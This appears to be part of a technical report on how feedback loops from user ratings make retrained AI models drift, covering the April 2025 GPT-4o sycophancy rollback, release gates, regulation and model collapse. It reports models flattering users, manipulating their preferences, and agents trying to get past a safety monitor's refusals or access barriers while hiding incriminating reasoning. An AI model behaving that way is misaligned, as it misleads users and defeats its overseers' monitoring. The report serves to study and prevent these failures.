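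This argument treats maximising the reward as the goal. If the reward is biased, resetting the reference lets the bias compound. But Ackermann and colleagues found that resets improved results on a summarisation task and led training to areas where the reward model was more accurate, so resets don't always make over-optimisation worse.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether a trait compounds over repeated updates. They gave a small Qwen model a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, and then trained it in cycles with DPO. In each cycle the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, as if users always liked the newest version better. The trait usually persisted or grew, sometimes to an extreme, when each cycle continued from the last model. When each cycle restarted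 from the original model, the trait grew in only one configuration, where it stopped growing after the second cycle.

The restarts changed both the starting weights and the reference, so the experiment can't show which change prevented the growth. Real users would probably object before a trait became extreme. Still, the result shows that a preference for the model's own recent outputs is enough to make a trait compound, even if nobody intended to strengthen it.

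*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared starting points for the language model over four rounds of training, collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model along the way. Restarting from the original weights each round was the most reliable. Models that continued from the previous round's weights often could not recover once they had over-optimised, and their average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. The models were small and the KL penalty was very weak, which made over-optimisation likely.

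A restart can keep what the developer has learned, because the old feedback can train the next version. But it repeats computing work and takes too long for a loop that updates every few hours. Wolf and colleagues also tried starting from weights partway between the last round's starting point and its result. Models trained this way improved steadily but did not catch up with full restarts in four rounds.

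A practical compromise is to change the reference model less often than the live model. The developer could keep the same reference for a month, replace it only with a version that has passed thorough tests, and occasionally retrain the original model on all the accepted feedback. If the retrained model performs as well as the live model but lacks a habit the live model has acquired, the feedback loop probably caused that habit.

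### Batch size, old data and update frequency

A larger batch reduces the influence of chance. Suppose two styles of reply are equally good and users approve of each half the time. With 100 ratings of each style, the approval rates will differ by 10 percentage points or more about one time in six, and an update could reinforce the style that happened to score higher. With 10,000 ratings of each, a gap that large is almost impossible. But a larger batch doesn't correct a real bias, such as users' preference for flattery, and only measures it more precisely.

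Old feedback can harm reinforcement learning, which works best on-policy, meaning on outputs from the current model. A reward model can still learn from older comparisons, because a judgement between two answers remains valid after the model has changed. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on comparisons from every round produced better results than those trained only on the latest ones.

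Old examples can also keep a model from drifting. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop in which a model trains only on outputs users have selected, while those outputs gradually change what users like. Whatever has an early advantage eventually takes over. If enough reference data is added, the loop instead settles on the same stable outcome wherever it starts.

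In the flattery example, the share of original examples affects where flattery levels off. Suppose each new model imitates a mixture of examples from the original model, 20% of which are flattering, and examples that follow the rising odds calculated above. Flattery levels off at about 39% if a fifth of the examples are original, and at about 24% if half are. Original examples also hold back improvements, so the developer should replace outdated ones with newer examples that people have checked.

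How often to update depends on the reference. With a moving reference, the total push over a week is the number of updates times $d/\beta$. A developer who switches from one update a week to one every five hours makes about 34 updates a week, and would have to multiply $\beta$ by 34 to keep the same weekly limit. Frequent updates keep the data fresh. They can also correct a mistake sooner, but only if the developer measures each update well enough to notice the mistake.

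Capping each source's share of the training data prevents one customer, task or signal from dominating. The developer must calculate that share from the data that remain after the cap is applied. If one company supplies 60,000 of 100,000 ratings and the cap is 10%, keeping 10,000 of its ratings is too many, because they would make up 20% of the remaining 50,000. The developer should keep about 4,400. Each type of signal also needs a cap, because kept edits could otherwise overwhelm the much rarer explicit ratings.

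### One user, one organisation or everyone

Training a separate adapter for each user or organisation limits the harm from a bad update to that user or organisation. But a smaller group supplies less feedback, so by Aouad and colleagues' formula its model should usually move less. A personal model also gets no feedback from people who might object to behaviour its user enjoys. An adapter for a whole organisation gets more varied feedback, although most of it may still come from the most active team.

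*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much personalizing a model adds. The researchers brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier. Each person talked with four models without knowing which was which: an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion weights, a copy trained with DPO on everyone's earlier ratings, a copy that also learned a short code for each user, and a model whose prompt described the user.

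| Model | Chosen for its opening reply | Rating after the conversation, compared with the ordinary model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a code for each user | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – |
| Prompted with a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the benefit came from training on the pooled ratings. The personal code added only about 1.5 points, and it made no statistically significant difference to which model people ranked first after the conversation. The prompted models did worse partly because their replies were shorter, and a stronger model might have made better use of the description. Each participant also gave only a small number of ratings, so years of daily use might produce a larger gain.

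The two trained models were more specific than the others, but also wordier, more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend. On a ten-point scale, sycophancy rose by 0.5 points and relationship-seeking by 0.6. People gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either trait, even after the researchers accounted for length. A feedback loop would compound under these conditions, because training strengthened the traits and users again gave them higher ratings, although one round of training is not itself a loop.

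Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users reproduced the overall order of the four models, but they matched the real person's favourite only 32% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. People's own ratings and rankings gave the same favourite 69% of the time. The simulated users also strongly preferred whichever model was listed first, ranking it best in 45% of trials and the last-listed model best in 7%.

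The simulated conversations also developed differently. When real people became more sycophantic towards the model, its next reply tended to become more sycophantic, and the reverse was also true. When simulated users became more sycophantic, the model's next reply tended to become less so. A developer can use simulated users to compare broad training methods, but tests with them may miss the reinforcement that makes a personal model drift. Before giving each user a personal adapter, the developer should run a trial with real people over several updates and include a group that receives only the shared model.

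## Deciding whether an updated model is released

A release gate is a test or review that an updated model must pass before users receive it. It is the last chance to catch errors that the choice of signals, the graders and the limits on training did not prevent. The best-documented failure of a release gate involved the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind OpenAI's ChatGPT.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

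OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is short and appeared in the week the company withdrew the update. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gives far more detail.

The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, mostly to improve its personality and helpfulness. For each update, staff often tested many small training changes separately and then combined them in a single model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data, and ChatGPT's memory of a user's earlier conversations. It also added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

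In its review, OpenAI used fixed sets of prompts to measure the model's mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, while tests for false statements and deception served mainly to track progress. Experienced staff also talked with the model at length in what they informally call "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test that compared thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

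The fixed tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI had to weigh the good test results against the testers' vague concerns, and it released the update.

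| April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began giving the update to users |
| Friday 25 | Completed the rollout |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 | Watched early use, concluded by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable, and changed the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

Fortune reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on the Tuesday that all free users were back on the earlier version and that he hoped paying users would follow later that day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. Before the rollback, according to OpenAI, it had been validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

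### What OpenAI established and what it suspects

OpenAI states as fact that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, that the thumbs reward was new, and that no release test covered sycophancy. It is less sure about the cause. Its "early assessment" is that changes which had each looked beneficial may have made the model more sycophantic when combined. It believes that together they weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

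Neither account reports an experiment in which OpenAI retrained the model without the thumbs reward. That reward may have been the main cause or only one of several.

Accounts also differ on what the testers said. According to a New York Times investigation, reprinted by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, engineers made many candidates and narrowed them to a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. A version that staff called HH stood out in the A/B tests. Four employees told the newspaper that people in the tests preferred its replies and were more likely to use it every day. According to the summary in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable*, the team responsible for the chatbot's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management released it anyway. OpenAI says that testers worried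 about tone and style but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

A written record of the testers' objections would settle the disagreement between the two accounts. In both, people who had spent time with the model had misgivings, but good user figures outweighed them. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) considered overriding those misgivings the biggest mistake of the episode.

### Approval on both sides of the gate

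OpenAI rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings in training, then counted thumbs-up ratings in its A/B test as evidence that the model had improved. If users approve of something that is bad for them, the training will produce more of it and the test will show an improvement.

A simple model makes this concrete. Suppose approval depends on how useful a reply is and on how much it flatters. An update changes usefulness by $\Delta Q$ and flattery by $\Delta S$, and each unit of flattery adds $b$ to approval. The change in approval is then

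$$\Delta A=\Delta Q+b\,\Delta S$$

If an update lowers approval by one point because it is less useful but raises it by three points through flattery, approval rises by two points overall and the update passes. A larger A/B test would only measure the two-point gain more precisely.

Choosing the candidate with the highest approval adds to the problem. If five versions are equally useful and differ only in how much they flatter, the most flattering one will be chosen. If flattery follows a bell curve across candidates, the chosen version will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations more flattering than a typical candidate when there are five candidates, and about 1.9 when there are 20. This can happen even if no training run used thumbs ratings as a reward.

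Measuring daily return visits doesn't solve this, because people may also come back for the flattery. A model that predicts approval doesn't solve it either. Meta proposed screening releases with a score that predicts heart reactions, after the score showed a 0.95 correlation with live results. Such a score could have predicted before launch that people would like OpenAI's update, but the A/B test had already shown that.

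### What makes a gate independent

An independent release check needs at least one measure that can get worse while user approval improves. To test for sycophancy, staff can write pairs of prompts that attribute the same weak business plan to the user in one prompt and to a rival in the other. If the model praises the plan in the first and criticises it in the second, it is adjusting its assessment to please the user. The score is based on the difference between the two answers, so it doesn't depend on whether users like them.

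The developer must keep the test prompts and the grader that scores them out of training, and limit how often a team can resubmit a model. If a flawed model has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck, and a team submits seven reworked versions with the same flaw, at least one will pass about 52% of the time, assuming the results are independent. Reworking a model until it passes is in effect training on the test by hand. A developer can guard against this by reserving a final set of prompts, using it once per candidate, and replacing any prompts that someone has studied to fix a failure.

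The developer should decide what to measure, and what result would block a release, before training starts, because people who have spent weeks on a model are tempted to excuse a bad result. The developer can still write the test cases after training, which guarantees that the model has not trained on them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document in which the company published its tests of the model, reports two tests that it built after training had finished. In one, a second model that checks for safety has just refused an agent's command. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get round the refusal in 5% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in none. In the other, the agent meets a barrier such as an access error, which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past in 64% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 19%.

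Astra had trained on other tasks that penalised unauthorised actions, so these tests measured whether that training carried over to new situations. OpenAI cautions that a test with no failures doesn't establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

### A release procedure

Before training, the developer writes down the tests, the thresholds and the name of the person who decides. The thresholds need thought because a rule against any decline would block almost every update. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the fast version of GPT-5 did significantly worse than GPT-4o in two categories of the disallowed-content tests, sexual exploitation and threatening hate speech. OpenAI released it anyway. Its researchers had read the sexual exploitation outputs and judged the violations to be of low severity, and the company promised improvements. The decision may have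 been reasonable, but outsiders could judge it better if OpenAI had published beforehand how large a decline it would accept.

Next, the developer tests the changes alone and together. Three changes give only eight combinations, including the unchanged model, so the developer can train and test them all. Ten changes give 1,024, so it is more practical to test each change alone, all ten together, and the full set with one change left out at a time. That takes 22 versions, including the unchanged model.

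Suppose 10% of the old model's replies are sycophantic and each of three changes alone raises this to 11%. If the effects added up, the combined model would be at 13%. If it is at 25%, the changes are reinforcing each other. Leaving out one change at a time might then show that the rate drops to 12% without the thumbs reward but stays above 20% when either of the others is removed. OpenAI's accounts contain no such comparison, so its explanation remains unconfirmed. If full training runs are too expensive, a developer can make the comparison on a smaller model, though the result is less certain to carry over to the full-size one.

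The developer should break every result down by type of user and task, since an average can hide serious harm to a small group.

Reviewers should then use the model, comparing the old and new versions without knowing which is which. They should also hold some long conversations, because flattery that seems pleasant in one reply can become alarming over thirty. If a tester reports that the model feels off, the company should delay the release until someone has worked out what the tester noticed and measured it. It need not cancel the update. OpenAI had good reason to hesitate over its testers' unease, because impressions are subjective and a company that cancels an update whenever somebody dislikes its tone will release very little. In April 2025, a delay of a few days to read replies to users who were wrong or upset would probably have been enough to investigate the testers' concerns.

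After that, the developer gives the update to a small share of users. The size of that share determines what the developer can detect. For example, a product with a million conversations a day might use the update for 1% of them, or 10,000 a day. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in complaints from 2% to 2.5% of conversations, the developer needs about 14,000 conversations on each version. Collecting them on the update takes about a day and a half. If a harm occurs once in 10,000 conversations, the developer must wait three days for a 95% chance that it appears at least once, and someone still has to recognise it.

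OpenAI's A/B test was a small release, and it failed because the company was measuring user approval. A staged release helps only if the developer reads a sample of conversations as well as tracking the counts. Telling users about the change also helps. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that it had included too little information in its release notes.

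The developer should set stop conditions before releasing the update to any users. One might be a 20% rise in the rate of sycophantic replies in a daily sample, and another might be a single confirmed case of the model encouraging someone to stop taking medication. The staff on duty need permission to act on these conditions without an executive's approval, including at weekends.

Finally, the previous version must be ready to run. The developer must save its standing instructions, the tools it can call and the software around it as well as its weights, because its behaviour depends on all of them. The developer should also practise switching back, since even OpenAI needed about a day to restore GPT-4o without causing new faults. Changing the standing instructions is much faster and can reduce the harm in the meantime, but OpenAI noted in the GPT-5 system card that this affects a model's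 outputs less than further training does.

Every learning component of the product needs this kind of gate. GPT-5 launched with a router, which decides which of several models answers each request. OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals that include when users switch models and how often they prefer a response. If the router learned to send upset users to the most agreeable model, ChatGPT could become more sycophantic without any change to the models.

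### When updates come several times a day

Cursor's five-hour cycle allows about 34 updates a week, too many for any team of reviewers to examine properly. Most release decisions therefore have to be based on automated tests, which creates two statistical problems.

Running many tests on each update can cause frequent false alarms. If an update faces 20 independent tests and each has a 5% chance of failing a harmless update, 64% of harmless updates will fail at least one. Staff would soon learn to ignore the failures. Repeating any failed test on new prompts, and blocking the update only if it fails the same test again, reduces the figure to about 5%, but some real faults will pass on the second attempt.

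Small losses can also add up. A gate that allows each update to score up to 0.3 points below the previous one could let the score fall by about 10 points in a week. The developer should therefore compare each update with the last version that people fully reviewed, and pause releases once the score has dropped by a set amount.

Developers update models often so that they can train on feedback to the current version, and slower releases make this harder. A developer could give the rapidly changing version only to a small group who have agreed to it, and give everyone else a version that people reviewed that week. The developer would still get feedback on the newest version, and a bad update would reach few people. Cursor's approach is somewhat similar, since it releases new checkpoints only to people who let the editor choose their model. But volunteers may differ from other users. Enthusiasts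 might reward long, elaborate answers that most people would find tiresome, so the weekly review should include ratings from outside the group.

Some harms appear too slowly for any gate in a five-hour cycle to catch. A developer that checks whether users still think the advice was good a month later will have released around 140 further updates before it gets an answer. A developer whose product gives advice about health, money or relationships has a strong reason to update less often.

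### What restoring an earlier version cannot undo

Restoring the old weights stops the new behaviour, but users' feedback on the bad version stays in the database. If the developer trains on the last 30 days of ratings, about a sixth of them will come from a flawed version that was live for five days. Many of those will be thumbs-up for flattery. The developer should label each rating with the model version it refers to, and keep ratings of a withdrawn version out of training until someone has examined them.

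If the developer also retrained a reward model on those ratings, it will keep rewarding flattery after the rollback, and the next update may bring the fault back. The developer therefore has to restore the earlier reward model along with the earlier language model, then rescore any examples the faulty reward model accepted.

Outputs that the developer has reused as training examples are harder to trace. For example, ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins was caused by the reward for its "Nerdy" personality. OpenAI retired that personality and never offered it with GPT-5.5, yet GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI found many examples containing these words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. A wider search also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI could clean the data by looking for particular words, but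 flattery has no such vocabulary, so a developer would need a classifier to find it, and the classifier would make errors.

Changing the model doesn't undo its effects on people, such as a job someone quit or a friendship they ended with the chatbot's encouragement. Some users will also have grown used to the flattering version and may rate the restored one lower, so ratings from the days after a rollback are poor evidence too.

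The earlier version may have a milder form of the same fault. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 in August 2025, it found that the model was sycophantic 69% less often than the latest GPT-4o with free users, and 75% less often with paying users. GPT-4o was therefore still flattering people well after OpenAI rolled back the April update.

### What developers have changed since

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a reviewer's judgement and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes offer early versions to volunteers. In its first account, it had promised to base its use of feedback more on long-term satisfaction.

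OpenAI published sycophancy test results within months. On fixed prompts resembling real conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the slower reasoning version scored 0.040, where lower is better. But OpenAI had also scored replies for sycophancy during GPT-5's training and used that score as a reward. GPT-5's system card doesn't say whether the same grader produced the published results. If it did, they partly reflect training against that grader. The reductions of 69% and 75% in live use are better evidence because they come from a random sample of real replies, though OpenAI called them preliminary, and they too would be weaker evidence if the training grader measured them.

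OpenAI then extended its tests to more serious effects on users. In October 2025, it compared two versions of ChatGPT's default model, from 15 August and 3 October, on new tests of emotional reliance and of responses to people in a mental health crisis. With GPT-5.1 the following month, it added both subjects to its standard safety review before release. By September 2026, when it tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was using long conversations in which a simulated user reacts to each reply and tries to draw out a bad one. The score is the share of all the model's messages that comply with policy, so a bad reply lowers the score even if the final reply is good. Astra did better than its predecessor on these tests.

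The Astra card also shows a safer way to use feedback. OpenAI collected conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models, and checked whether Astra repeated those errors. A model can't pass this test by pleasing people. The test works only if the developer keeps those conversations out of the training data.

For Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that could block even its own staff from using the model, followed by a period of restricted use. It also simulated a release by running the model on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. On matched tasks, a judge raised about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the judge looked for misbehaviour in the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI separately found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write down incriminating thoughts. Some of the drop could therefore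 be because Astra's misbehaviour was harder to see.

Other developers have published less about how they use test results to decide whether to release a model. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models alongside its own in 2025 and found some sycophancy in most of them, but a comparison of finished models doesn't show what either company would refuse to release. Cursor blocks checkpoints that do significantly worse on its tests but hasn't published what counts as significant. OpenAI's system cards don't give a sycophancy score that would stop a launch.

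### Legal rules for systems that keep learning

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, covers feedback loops in "high-risk" systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, or reduce it "as far as possible", and must take measures against any such loops that remain. Article 15(5) requires protection against data poisoning where appropriate.

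These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, postponed them. According to Mondaq, Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive purposes, includes hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

| Rule | Systems covered | When it applies |
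|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit assessment | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk systems already in use before those dates | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but by 2 August 2030 in any case for systems meant for public authorities |
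| US guidance on change control plans | AI-enabled medical devices | Since August 2025, as a recommendation |

Learning from ratings does not by itself make a general chatbot or code editor high-risk, so Article 15 would probably not have covered the GPT-4o update. A company that sells a model for ranking job applicants and retrains it on recruiters' choices would have to comply. An older system could also come under the Act if updates change its design enough.

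The Act also affects how a developer can release updates. A high-risk system has to go through a conformity assessment, which is a procedure for showing that it meets the requirements, and a "substantial modification" means going through it again. Doing that every five hours would be impossible. But the definition in Article 3(23), which the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows unchanged, covers only changes that the developer had not planned in the first assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out the exception for systems that keep learning: changes to the system and its performance don't count if the developer determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the first assessment must have covered them. (The Commission's online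 copy of Article 43 does not yet include the 2026 amendments.)

A developer can't determine in advance what next month's users will approve of, but it can specify which signals the model will learn from, how much each update may change it, which tests it must pass and the range in which its performance will stay. Adding a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would be hard to defend as a planned change unless the documentation had mentioned it. Article 43 doesn't specify how detailed the description has to be.

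The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends a plan in three parts: the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. The agency reviews the plan when the manufacturer applies to sell the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that such guidance creates no legally enforceable duties.

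The FDA checks a device maker's plan before the device goes on sale. But under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, the developer of a system for hiring, education or credit assessment checks its own plan, in a conformity assessment that involves no outside body.

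## Watching for drift over many updates

Drift is a change in a model's behaviour that builds up over many updates. Each change can be too small to fail a release test, so a model can pass every test and still end up behaving very differently from the original.

A constant bias in the feedback is enough to cause drift as updates compound, but a deployed model can also change the feedback it receives. It may alter what its users ask for, believe and prefer. Dissatisfied users may leave, so a growing share of the ratings comes from people who like the model as it is. The model's outputs may also become training data, either directly as accepted answers or through code and web pages that people wrote with its help. Each of these effects makes new data fit the current model better, so approval can stay high while the model drifts.

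### When a model changes the data that developers judge it on

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that affect what they predict. If a bank judges an applicant a bad risk and charges a high interest rate, the rate makes default more likely, and the bank's records then seem to confirm its judgement.

Let $\theta$ stand for a model's weights, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that arises once that model is in use, and $\ell$ for its error on one example $Z$. The performative risk is the model's average error on the data it brings about:

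$$\text{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this one brings about:

$$\theta_{\text{PS}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{PS}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A model is stable when retraining it on data from its own deployment leaves it unchanged. Drift has then stopped, but the model may still be a bad one. For example, if people get used to whichever answer length a chatbot gives them, retraining could keep its answers long even if short ones would serve people better.

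| Users | Approve of long answers | Approve of short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Used to long answers | 70% | 60% |
| Used to short answers | 65% | 80% |

If the chatbot now gives long answers, a week-long A/B test will show that they please 70% of users and short answers please 60%, so long answers are stable. Short answers would also be stable, and would please 80% of users after a few months, but the developer can't learn this from people who are used to long ones. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) explains that a developer can judge stability using only the data a model has produced, but judging optimality requires comparing that data with what a different model would have produced.

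Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable point close to the optimal one if the error is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, a bowl with one lowest point) and a small change in the model has only a small effect on the data. A large language model's error doesn't form such a bowl, so the guarantee doesn't cover a live chatbot. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining settles on the model with the highest performative risk.

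A low performative risk isn't always good for people either. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model's prediction about a coin toss shifts the coin's bias. Suppose heads has a 70% chance when the model predicts 50%, and every 10 percentage points added to the prediction add 2.5 points to the true chance. The stable model predicts about 77%, which matches the true chance. The optimal model predicts 90% when the true chance is only 80%, yet its average squared error is lower (0.170 against 0.179) because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Similarly, a model that predicts users' behavior could lower its error by making them more predictable.

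### Preferences that the system can influence

Most training methods treat a person's preferences as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let them change during use. If $c_t$ is the person's state of mind at step $t$, and $R_{c_t}(a_t)$ is how that person would then score the system's action $a_t$, a system that maximises ratings as they arrive is maximising

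$$\sum_t R_{c_t}(a_t)$$

In one example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. Showing him one loses the system 100 points but also turns him into a believer, who gives 100 points for each later one. By the third step the system has gained more points than it lost, so the best strategy for collecting points is to convert him.

Scoring every action by Bob's initial preferences would prevent this, if the developer recorded them before he changed. If the developer learns Bob's preferences only after his conversion, the best strategy by those preferences is to keep him a believer, even if he begins to have doubts. Retraining the reward model from time to time may not help, because Bob will report that he likes what he is getting.

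Optimising for immediate reactions removes some of the incentive for slow persuasion, but it favours clickbait, which attracts clicks at first but reduces trust later. Carroll and colleagues note that this problem was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They compare eight possible objectives and find that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of their proposals allows influence only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as being left alone, which in Bob's case would prevent the system from doing anything.

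These are small mathematical examples without users, so they show that the incentive can exist but not how strong it is in any product. They also define influence by comparing a person's preferences with how they would have developed without the system, which a developer can't observe in someone who uses it every day.

### When dissatisfied users leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe how departures feed back into training. If group $k$ has $n_k$ users at update $t$, its expected size at the next update is

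$$n_k^{(t+1)}=n_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k)+b_k$$

where $R_k$ is the model's average error for that group, $\nu(R_k)$ the share of users who stay at that level of error, and $b_k$ the number of newcomers. A badly served group shrinks, the next model learns less from it, and its members get even worse service. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a sampling feedback loop and warns that a group can disappear from the training data altogether.

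Suppose 10,000 people start using a product in January. Half want chatty answers and half want brief ones. Everyone who remains rates the model honestly, and half of those it serves badly leave before the next update. At first the model serves 80% of the chatty group and 60% of the brief group well. Each update raises the chatty group's figure by 5 percentage points and lowers the brief group's by 5.

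| Updates so far | Chatty group | Brief group | Approval among remaining users | People served well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 70% | 7,000 |
| 1 | 4,500 | 4,000 | 71% | 6,025 |
| 2 | 4,163 | 3,100 | 73% | 5,296 |
| 3 | 3,954 | 2,325 | 76% | 4,803 |

Approval rises by six points while the number of people served well falls by almost a third. Even if the developer had never changed the model, departures alone would have raised approval to about 72% over the same period. New users can hide the decline by keeping the total number of users steady. The developer can detect it by tracking everyone who joined in the same month and treating anyone who left as badly served. Measured this way, the share of users served well falls from 70% to 48%.

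Hashimoto and colleagues tested part of this process with real people. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk copied tweets written in African-American or Standard American English, using autocomplete systems trained on different mixtures of the two. They then said how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using the system. The researchers collected 1,000 responses and used them to simulate many rounds of users leaving and the system being retrained.

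With ordinary training, users of African-American English had a median satisfaction of 3.7 out of 5, and 70% of them stayed. Training that put more weight on the worst-served examples raised these figures to 4.0 and 85%, but slightly worsened results for the other group. However, nobody actually abandoned a product, and the researchers assigned each worker a dialect that may not have been their own.

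This remedy also conflicts with the defences against feedback poisoning. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker's examples can look like those of a badly served minority, so giving such examples more weight could amplify an attack. Applying a fairness rule at each update isn't a complete answer either. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows that such rules can widen the gap between groups over time if they equalise something other than what makes people leave.

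### When outputs return as training data

Model collapse is the gradual loss of quality or variety in models that train on text or images generated by earlier models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) tested this by fine-tuning a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text. The model wrote a continuation for every passage, the next model trained on those continuations, and the process repeated for nine generations. Perplexity on real text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better, started at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points in later models trained without the original data. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly, although those models also trained for longer.

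Rare content tends to disappear first, because a sample can miss it by chance. If one kind of answer makes up 0.1% of a model's outputs and the next update trains on a sample of 1,000 outputs, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no answers of that kind.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that earlier experiments had thrown old data away. They trained small language models on simple children's stories. For each new generation of models, they either replaced the existing stories with model-written ones or added the model-written ones to the collection. Replacement made the models steadily worse, while accumulation held the error steady or reduced it. In their test with pictures of faces, accumulation only slowed the decline, and the model no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses, though it still varied larger features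 such as gender.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that mixing in real data generally doesn't eliminate model collapse unless the generated share shrinks to almost nothing. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this disagreement to definitions, and found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. Some researchers count any loss compared with training on real data alone, while others count only errors that grow without limit, so the same result can be a collapse under the first definition but not the second. Schaeffer and colleagues expect that errors will not grow without limit as long as real data accumulates, but that models will lose some rare cases.

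None of these experiments involved users, and neither the warnings nor the reassurance applies directly to live feedback. Schaeffer and colleagues consider full replacement unrealistic because developers keep their old text when they train a new model from scratch. But a loop that stays on-policy by training only on the latest version's outputs does replace its data at every update. Users' reactions also bring in information from outside the model, which Shumailov and colleagues' models never received.

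### Models that train on one another's selected outputs

Earlier theoretical work by Ferbach and colleagues found that a model trained on its own outputs gradually moves towards what people like if they pick the outputs they prefer in each round. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied what happens when two models also train on each other's selected outputs. This can happen unplanned in a live product. For instance, the code that a programmer leaves in a file may come partly from another company's assistant.

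In their main experiment, one image generator was supposed to learn warm colours and the other cool colours. A program that measured hue chose pictures in place of people. The researchers then raised the selected share of the warm model's training data from 50% to 60%. This improved the warm model's score when up to 30% of its generated data came from the cool model, but worsened it above that level, because many of the extra pictures had been selected for cool colours.

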